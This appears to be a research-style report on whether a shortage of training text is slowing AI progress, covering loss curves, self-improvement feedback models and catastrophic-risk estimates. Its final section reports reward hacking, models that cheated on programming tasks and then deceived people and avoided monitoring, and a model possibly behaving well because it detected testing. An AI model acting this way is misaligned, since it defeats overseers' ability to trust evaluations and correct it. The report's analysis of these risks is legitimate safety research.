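### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The most likely explanation for the bend in METR's line is that OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs after a long delay. gw (2026) makes this case in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, citing SemiAnalysis for the claim that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known internally as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to when the line bends. On this account, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining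 problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use the chips it had acquired during the delay.

The timing also allows for another scale-up between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in November 2026. gw estimates that five or six months passed between the two, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw does not claim to have shown that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

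A rough calculation supports the idea. If the compute available for pretraining grew fourfold a year, OpenAI would need a 16-fold increase to catch up after two missed years. The compute needed to produce the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on E, the loss of an ideal predictor, which is unknown for OpenAI's code. With the exponents of the Chinchilla formula, the fall would take about 19 times as much compute if E is 0.5, so the delayed increase would account for almost all of it. If E is 0.6, the fall would take about 74 times as much compute, and better methods or data would have to account for the rest. Those exponents were fitted to web text and could be different for code, so the calculation shows only that the delay is large enough to be a serious explanation.

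The other possibility is that pretraining research itself has sped up and will stay faster. overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Another internal model, which METR left out of its fit, has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's curve also offers some support, because a delay at OpenAI can't explain why loss fell faster at a rival. More chips across the industry or AI's growing help with research might explain the faster fall.

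Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. But if 2026 was mostly a catch-up, the better guide is the average since GPT-4, which is 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. At that pace the same step would take one and a half to two years. Nine months of data after the bend are too few to tell which explanation is right, because a company that is catching up would look the same as one that has permanently sped up until the catch-up ended.

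### Whether the test is misleading

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase reports this concern and doubts it is right, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The tokenizer is one possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 0.91 would appear to have a loss of 0.96. The first of METR's lines falls by less than that in two years. Such an error could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which would make the later acceleration look sharper than it was. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

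The small size of the test set is probably a lesser problem. All 13 models had to predict the same code, so an unusually easy sample would have been easy for all of them. Chance therefore affects the differences between models less than it affects any one model's score.

It matters more that the test set contains only OpenAI's own code. A company could lower a model's loss on such a test by training it on more code, without making it better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the dull details that may bring future gains in pretraining. Newer models may also have been trained on more code that resembles the test set, even if the test set itself was kept out of their training data. And if earlier models helped write the test code, later models trained on similar output might predict it more easily. OpenAI has not published enough about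 the test set for outsiders to check.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Ivanov found a strong correlation between losses on different kinds of text, which suggests that a model's loss on code is a fair guide to its loss on prose. But the rewritten text that Roberts and colleagues used helped mostly with code. A company using the same technique could report a large fall in loss on code while its model's loss on ordinary prose stayed the same.

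The measurement problems therefore cast more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on whether it happened. Only a fairly large error in OpenAI's figures could explain away the whole fall of about 0.15, and Anthropic's loss also fell on a different test.

### Data, compute and methods

Neither company's curve shows how much each input contributed to the fall in loss. Raschka reads OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining is not reaching a plateau, but he would still like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. That would show whether a tenfold increase in compute now brings 70% of the reduction in loss that the previous tenfold increase did, or only 46%.

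A chart of models' loss over time would not settle whether a shortage of text has slowed progress, because a developer can offset the shortage with better methods. Suppose a company has used up its new text but learns to filter and rewrite what it has. Its loss keeps falling, and its chart looks like that of a company with plenty of text. The company would have done better with more text, but a chart of actual models cannot show how much better.

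Better methods and data selection seem to account for much of the recent progress. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is at most about two and a half times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so scale alone probably doesn't explain the fall in Anthropic's loss. The largest disclosed training set, which belongs to an open-weight model, has also not grown since April 2025. If closed developers' training sets have stayed about the same size, the gains of 2026 came from using text better, which is also what a developer would have to do under a ceiling on data.

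### Capability did not follow loss

The capability measures don't show a slowdown either, but they sped up at a different time. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score had grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. OpenAI's loss was almost flat for most of that faster period.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet the score rose 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3. Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight models took more than a year and a half to improve by that much, even though their loss was falling. According to Techkoll, Kaplan describes the same effect at Anthropic, where large-scale RL raised scores a great deal but hardly changed loss.

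To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores and compared how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. On the three measures that sped up, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. But several other accelerating curves predicted the later scores almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Developers also began to use more RL, longer written reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months, and it isn't possible to separate these causes from the scores alone.

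In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models, which pulled ahead and became the frontier. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did at first. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic later.

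If that is right, a company can get a large increase in capability from RL even when its loss is not improving. It may get the full benefit only once, because RL compute can't keep growing so quickly after it has caught up with pretraining. The experience of 2024 and 2025 therefore shows how well RL can make up for weak pretraining at first, but may overstate how well it could do so for ten years.

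### Why the two measures diverged again

The pattern reversed in 2026. Loss began to fall much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), changed trend around the same time. OpenAI's models from that winter fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 on Epoch AI's ECI in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 twelve weeks later. This rate of about 14 points a year is close to the 13.3 that Ivanov found for the best open-weight models, even though OpenAI's pretraining had just started to improve again. The comparison is rough because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between the two scores.

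On December 5, 2026, METR offered a possible explanation in a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens together, and this skill can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. The share of OpenAI models' strength that came from this skill, rather than from lower loss, has varied over time. Both indexes let a model write at any length before answering, so their scores reflect this skill, while loss does not.

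Loss measures one prediction at a time, and every prediction starts from text that is already correct. A model solving a long problem has to build on its own earlier steps, including the wrong ones. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will finish without a mistake in 37% of attempts. If it learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, it will succeed 61% of the time, though it may be no better at predicting the next token in somebody else's code. Consistent with this, overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

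On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 because its models learned to use long answers, and kept rising in 2026 because the underlying predictor improved. The index would look like a single straight line even though the source of the gains had changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

There are also simpler explanations. An index point has no fixed relation to a unit of loss, so a sevenfold change in one need not produce a visible change in the other. There may also be too few harder tests to detect a recent improvement. METR's capability update of November 2026 describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Finally, a better pretrained model may need months of RL before it does better on tests.

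The effect of a data ceiling depends most on whether METR's hypothesis is right. If gains from RL and long answers were already slowing in 2026, then better pretraining kept capability on trend. A ceiling that stopped pretraining from improving would then slow overall progress more noticeably than in 2024, because other gains would offset less of the loss. If gains from RL and long answers are still as strong as before, better pretraining should eventually push capability above its trend, and losing it would only return progress to the earlier rate.

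### Text in general and code in particular

The evidence against a ceiling is fairly good for code. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, and loss on it fell faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-4. This is a little surprising, since Reflection had to repeat code more than any other kind of text when it trained Beam. But a leading AI company has code that is not on the public web, such as its own codebase and the work of people who use its programming tools. Models can also write new code and run it to see whether it works. A shortage of code may be easier to overcome than a shortage of any other kind of text.

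That is also why the result does not carry over easily to other text. A history book cannot be checked by running it, and rewriting one adds no facts that the author left out. For text in general, the evidence is Anthropic's curve and the correlation Ivanov found between different kinds of text. Both are evidence against a ceiling, but they are weak evidence about whether models are still learning the rare facts and specialist knowledge that synthetic text replaces worst. These make up a small share of any test set, so a model could stop learning them with almost no effect on its average loss.

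The conclusion also depends on when a ceiling began to bind. A ceiling that had been binding since 2023 or 2024 would by now have reduced developers' yearly progress in pretraining by around half, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's steady improvement and the rapid fall at both companies in 2026. A ceiling that began to bind in 2026 would have reduced it by about a tenth, and a catch-up as large as OpenAI's would hide that completely. Epoch AI's central estimate was that text would run out in 2028, so its forecast implied no visible slowdown yet.

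Companies could provide better evidence by publishing each model's training compute and its loss on several kinds of text separately. If loss kept falling on code but levelled off on reference works and scholarly prose, that would be an early sign of a ceiling. It could appear well before any change in overall loss or in scores on tests that consist mostly of mathematics and programming.

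## Whether a data shortage could stop AI from speeding up its own improvement

The highest estimates of AI risk and the highest forecasts of economic growth assume that AI will speed up AI research, so that progress gets faster as models get better. A shortage of text could weaken that cycle, but faster research could also end the shortage if it leads to models that learn more from the same text.

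### The feedback model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their economic model, an AI system's capability depends on algorithms, compute and data, and greater capability speeds up the work of improving algorithms. They measure algorithms by their efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. For example, training a model to GPT-2's pretraining loss took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, so algorithms became 700 times as efficient by that measure.

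Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or compute. The answer depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithms accelerate by themselves if

direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to research) > 1.

The direct effect is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the discovery of new ones. The two links in brackets are how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research speeds up when capability rises.

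The sum has to exceed one for growth to speed up, because growth is measured relative to the current level. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, researchers have to make twice as much absolute progress each month to keep the same growth rate. If the sum is 1.1, monthly progress rises 2.14-fold and the growth rate goes up by 7%, but if it is 0.9, monthly progress rises only 1.87-fold and the growth rate falls by 7%.

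In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, because the easiest ideas tend to be found first. Estimates for software and AI are also below one, so the loop through capability has to make up the difference. Automating all AI research might therefore not be enough. In this model, progress still slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

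### Where a data ceiling enters

A data shortage can make the elasticities smaller, even though data does not appear in the condition. The link from algorithms to capability is the most vulnerable to a shortage. An algorithm that uses compute more efficiently lets a developer train a larger model for the same money, but making a model larger improves it less and less when the amount of text is fixed.

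Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, the link from algorithms to capability is 2 and the link from capability to research is 0.3. The sum is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a data ceiling then lowers the link from algorithms to capability to 1.2, the sum falls to 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and progress slows unless the developer adds researchers or compute.

Those elasticities are invented, but the Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much the link would weaken. The table below uses the earlier example of a developer with 300 trillion tokens. It treats each efficiency gain as extra compute, all of it used to make the model larger.

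| Gain in efficiency since text ran out | Value of a further 1% gain, compared with unlimited text | Link from algorithms to capability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 10-fold | 61% | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 100-fold | 33% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1,000-fold | 16% | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The sum drops below one once algorithms are about 2.5 times as efficient as they were when the text ran out. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about ten months.

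Capability could stop accelerating even sooner, because research might speed up while each discovery adds less to capability than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues show that capability accelerates only if the sum exceeds one by enough to offset the weakening of the link. In the example, the sum must exceed one by about 0.2 from the moment text runs out, so a sum of 1.1 would be too small.

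The table probably overstates the effect, because reinforcement learning (RL) can raise capability without lowering loss and because some algorithmic progress reduces the need for data.

### The 15% threshold

To compare the condition with real figures, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at one because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability. They estimate this from how ECI scores rise with training compute, which is by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase. The third is the increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

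Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one ECI point. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, according to *When AI builds itself*. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But they think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold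 soon.

Newer reports give higher figures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal estimates by Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. Over 16 points that would be 17% a point, above the threshold. However, the newer models score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points and is smaller per point. Staff time is also only part of research effort. If compute for experiments counts for as much as labour, 12 times the labour amounts to about 3.5 times the effort, or 8% a point over 16 points. Whether the loop is already strong enough therefore depends heavily on how much experiments limit research.

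A data ceiling would raise the threshold. The figure of 6.5 comes from models whose training data generally grew with their compute. If the link weakened as in the table, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 25% after a tenfold gain in efficiency and to about 47% after a hundredfold gain. Even the most generous reading of the 12-fold gain would then fall well short of the threshold.

### Whether better algorithms need less data

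In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". This includes better filtering of web text and the post-training data on which companies spend large sums. Patel and Han's experiments support the claim for small models. Newer data accounted for about two-thirds of the compute savings, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that share also held at the largest companies and they could not improve their data further, the same research effort would produce about a third as much progress. The return to research would fall from one to about a third, which would raise the threshold to around 45% with nothing else changed. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text is a one-time gain, but they are more hopeful about post-training data, because companies are only beginning to learn how to build practice environments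 and AI could help design them. They also cite an essay on automating software engineering, by Ege Erdil and two co-authors, as a further argument that a lack of good data could limit capability.

The main evidence on the other side is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found that most algorithmic progress in language models is data-augmenting, meaning it has the same effect as giving the developer more text. In the Chinchilla formula, an algorithm that makes each token twice as useful is equivalent to doubling D. A developer with a fixed stock of text could then keep lowering both the data term and the size term of the loss, so better algorithms would not have to become less effective at raising capability.

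These two positions overlap, because a better filter makes the average token more useful and can therefore count either as progress in data or as an algorithm that uses data more efficiently. They differ on whether such gains can continue once the supply of new text stops. Past progress is an uncertain guide, because developers were collecting more text throughout the period and could choose the best of it.

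Some of the strongest methods for training with less data, such as training ensembles, use much more compute, but self-sustaining acceleration by definition must happen without growth in compute. A developer with more chips each year could still use those methods. Its progress would then depend on the supply of chips as well as on the feedback loop.

A data shortage could lead researchers to find more data-saving algorithms than history suggests. Appendix A of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers why so much algorithmic progress helps mainly at large scale. One possible answer is that researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without that growth. The same argument applies to data. Halving the amount of text needed for training was of little use while the web still had plenty of unused text, but it would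 be very useful in a shortage.

AI may be fairly good at this kind of research, because a computer can score each attempt to reach the lowest loss on a fixed text. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But faster code saves compute rather than data, so this kind of improvement loses value under a data ceiling.

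Agents can also run out of easy improvements. METR asked them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

### Data from using AI

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models data as a by-product of economic activity. The data makes already automated tasks more productive and allows AI to take over new ones, which leads to more activity and more data.

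Cunningham and colleagues cite *Data-Driven Automation* among the works supporting a data bottleneck, but its result is more mixed. In its model, data can eventually allow AI to do every task, though the last stretch is slow. The share of tasks done by people falls as a power law in time, because each additional batch of data helps less. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for instance, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it took to reach 10%. When firms can also invest their profits in more capital, the model still produces explosive growth.

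For a single AI company, the equivalent loop runs through a product that generates training data as customers use it. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model, and a similar one in which revenue pays for more chips. The data loop could offset a shortage of web text, but its strength is unknown. They found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and they expect loops through the wider economy to work more slowly than those inside a laboratory.

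### The skills that self-improvement needs

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. A shortage of data about law, medicine or management could therefore greatly reduce the benefit to most of the economy without stopping self-improvement.

This outcome is more likely because the data that are easiest to replace cover large parts of AI research, such as writing code and running short experiments, which models can practise with automatic scoring. Other research skills are harder to practise. It may take months to find out whether a choice of problem was right, and Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of "taste" among the reasons that human labour could remain a bottleneck. In that case, the data shortage would weaken the link from capability to research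 rather than the one from algorithms to capability.

Anthropic has some early evidence on judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that could see how each session ended preferred Opus 4.5's choice to the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because the human had done poorly in every case. But examples of research decisions are rare on the web, and the test shows that an AI company's own work can supply them.

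Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall for this or any other reason, because all the capabilities it measures have so far kept improving on trend.

### Measured speed-ups

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration,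 and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make steady acceleration more plausible.

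The acceleration began in late 2025. According to nostalgebraist, that is when Anthropic started to get large gains from RL, so RL may also have contributed. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed at that point. It credits AI with most of the later acceleration, but its reasons are not public because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

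Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Both companies can use the same public web, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the difference. They may use AI for research in different ways or measure progress differently.

Even a true doubling would not show that acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and the model's condition assumes that compute is not growing. AI could also double the pace once and then not increase it any further.

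Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Part of that progress comes from training compute, which has not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. She settles on roughly 10 times after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Adding data to her calculation as a third equal input, one that AI could not speed up, would replace the square with a cube and require 8 to 27 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

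Another estimate is based on how much code engineers produce. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that researchers' effective output has at least doubled if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for each stage of the feedback loop. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort, because a lack of compute for experiments could still limit that effort. He also thinks a given amount of effort improves models a bit more than he had assumed. Overall, he considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before but far from inevitable.

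A data ceiling would mainly affect the last of these stages, the step from research effort to better models. Davidson does not discuss data, and METR's measurements come from a period when pretraining was still improving quickly. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the supply of data was examined. Epoch AI's central estimate of when public text will be used up is 2028, which also falls outside those 12 months.

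## How slower progress would change estimates of catastrophic risk

A data ceiling would probably delay the most capable models, even if AI could still speed up its own improvement. The delay should lower the risk of catastrophe over the next few years. Its effect on risk over a lifetime is much less clear, because that depends on how people use the delay and how developers train models in the meantime.

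Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes an enormous number of deaths or permanently takes control away from people. Some forecasters think the danger is so close that a ceiling would help only if it took effect almost immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

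### Arrival and outcome

The simplest way to split a risk estimate is

risk by a date = chance that dangerous capability arrives by then × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Dangerous capability could mean doing AI research without people, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or guiding someone through making a weapon.

The chance that dangerously capable AI arrives by a given date depends mostly on the speed of progress. If models improve half as fast from now on, they will be only as capable at the end of 2030 as they would otherwise have been at the end of 2028. But a shortage of text would slow some abilities more than others. Models can practise hacking and much of AI research with reinforcement learning (RL) more easily than law or management, so a data ceiling could slow progress on a general capability index more than progress in some of the most dangerous abilities.

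The chance of catastrophe once dangerous models arrive depends partly on when they arrive, because a later date leaves more time to prepare. It also depends on the pace of progress. If models take two years to go from bungling an attack to carrying it out reliably, the failures serve as warnings, but if they take two months, there may be no time to react. The training method affects how likely a model is to pursue goals that nobody intended. And the more groups that have a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to misuse it or lose control of it.

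### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives dangerous capability a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by 2100. If it arrives, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the same year. The risk of catastrophe is then 10% by the end of 2030 and 18% by 2100.

Now suppose a data ceiling freezes loss immediately and halves the speed of progress, roughly the slowdown Ivanov found for open-weight models with loss held constant. The chance that dangerous capability arrives by the end of 2030 falls to 15%, so the risk of catastrophe by then falls from 10% to 3%. Even at half speed, the capability has plenty of time to arrive by 2100, so the lifetime risk is still 18%.

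The delay reduces lifetime risk only if the world gets safer in the meantime. Suppose safety research and regulation halve the chance of catastrophe, from 20% to 10%, for any capability that arrives after 2030. Without a ceiling, the lifetime risk is then 50% × 20% + 40% × 10%, or 14%. With the ceiling, it is 15% × 20% + 75% × 10%, or 10.5%. The ceiling lowers the risk because it shifts 35 percentage points of the probability of arrival to after 2030, when catastrophe is less likely.

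| Illustrative case | Arrival by end of 2030 | Risk by end of 2030 | Risk by 2100, no better preparation | Risk by 2100, better prepared after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 50% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| Ceiling from end of 2028 | 30% | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| Ceiling from end of 2026 | 15% | 3% | 18% | 10.5% |
| Ceiling from end of 2026, and RL makes catastrophe a quarter more likely | 15% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 13.1% |

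The last row covers the possibility that developers who run short of text switch to a more dangerous training method. The risk by 2030 is still far below 10%, but without better preparation the lifetime risk is higher than it would be with no ceiling. With better preparation, the ceiling reduces lifetime risk as long as the switch raises the chance of catastrophe by less than a third.

At first, a data ceiling could do little more than halve the speed of progress. Ivanov's 95% interval runs from 35% to 75% of the usual speed, and at 75% the risk by 2030 would be 6%. Loss would also keep falling under a real ceiling, because developers could keep making models larger. In the earlier calculation with 300 trillion tokens and compute growing fourfold a year, fixed text removes about a third of the pretraining progress over four years. If pretraining accounts for about half of all progress, this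 would delay progress by eight months by the end of 2030 and lower the risk by then from 10% to about 7%.

### What published forecasts assume about data

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Its model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), estimates how much effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally set that level using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a software task a model can complete. The August update added two alternative ways to set it, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

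The supply of text is not one of these anchors, so the forecaster would have to add a data ceiling to the model, which they could do by assuming slower growth in effective compute or in the speed-up.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that a shortage of text would not violate because it would not be deliberate.

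A data ceiling might not do much to change a forecast in which a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate is that text will run out a year later, in 2028, although its 80% interval begins in 2026. The shorter someone's timeline, the less a future shortage of text should affect it.

New evidence about the pace of progress has also moved these forecasts more than uncertainty about the stock of text would. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that, over about three months, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By comparison, halving the estimated stock of text brings forward the date it runs out by less than ten months.

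The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave much later dates, though for a different milestone. The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of past predictions. The survey has no separate input for data, so each answer already includes any allowance the person made for a shortage. A ceiling that begins around 2028 could affect these forecasts much more than the AI Futures Project's, because it would be in place for most of the years before the forecast dates. The panel answered in April and May, before METR estimated how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research.

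Two other publications include slower progress among their scenarios. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It says bottlenecks in data or energy, for example, could cause a slowdown. In the OECD's scenarios to 2030, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and a data ceiling would fit either of the first two. Anyone using these scenarios in a risk estimate has to supply the probabilities.

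### What the extra time could achieve

The strongest reason to expect a ceiling to reduce risk is that it would give preparations time to catch up. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that alignment, security and society's readiness for self-improving AI are all inadequate, so slowing down would help now. According to 机器之心, Anthropic acted on similar concerns in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' parameters from theft.

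Six weeks is short compared with the eight months in the gradual version of the worked example. But a company that postpones training to work on safety has set that time aside for safety, while one that runs out of text has a strong incentive to put its best researchers to work on finding more data or training with less. Some safety research also depends on studying strong models or using them as assistants, so it would slow down. A year of delay from a data ceiling is therefore likely to produce less than a year's worth of extra safety work.

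More time should also help lawmakers, but only if they regulate the actual sources of AI progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws governing advanced AI are largely based on the assumption that greater capability comes from larger pretraining runs. If pretraining hits a limit and developers make progress in other ways, such as having models reason for longer before answering, those laws could fail to cover the risk.

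Events since then support the warning. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. A shortage of text would give developers another reason to use compute for experiments and synthetic data rather than for one enormous run. Lawmakers would have longer to fix the threshold, but they would need to recognize that slower pretraining had not made the fix less urgent.

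### Whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous

A shortage of text would push companies towards reinforcement learning, as would an agreed limit on pretraining. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

One reason is that more training makes models more prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flawed graders. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and that faulty ones contributed to some of the alignment incidents the company recently disclosed. Kaplan expects companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by training smaller, cheaper models and putting them through very intense RL.

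The bad habits can also spread beyond the task where models learned them. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and avoid monitoring, sometimes in situations that the training had not covered.

Kaplan also published scores for four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. In an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the scores improved with the strength of the pretrained model:

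| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He suggests that a stronger pretrained model generalises better from alignment training. If so, a data ceiling would do harm both by making developers rely on more RL and by leaving them with weaker pretrained models to apply it to.

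This evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four models at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of RL, because the four Claude models differ in size and capability. Their scores are therefore better evidence of the benefits of strong pretraining than of the dangers of extra RL. A direct test would compare two equally capable models, one with better pretraining and one with more RL.

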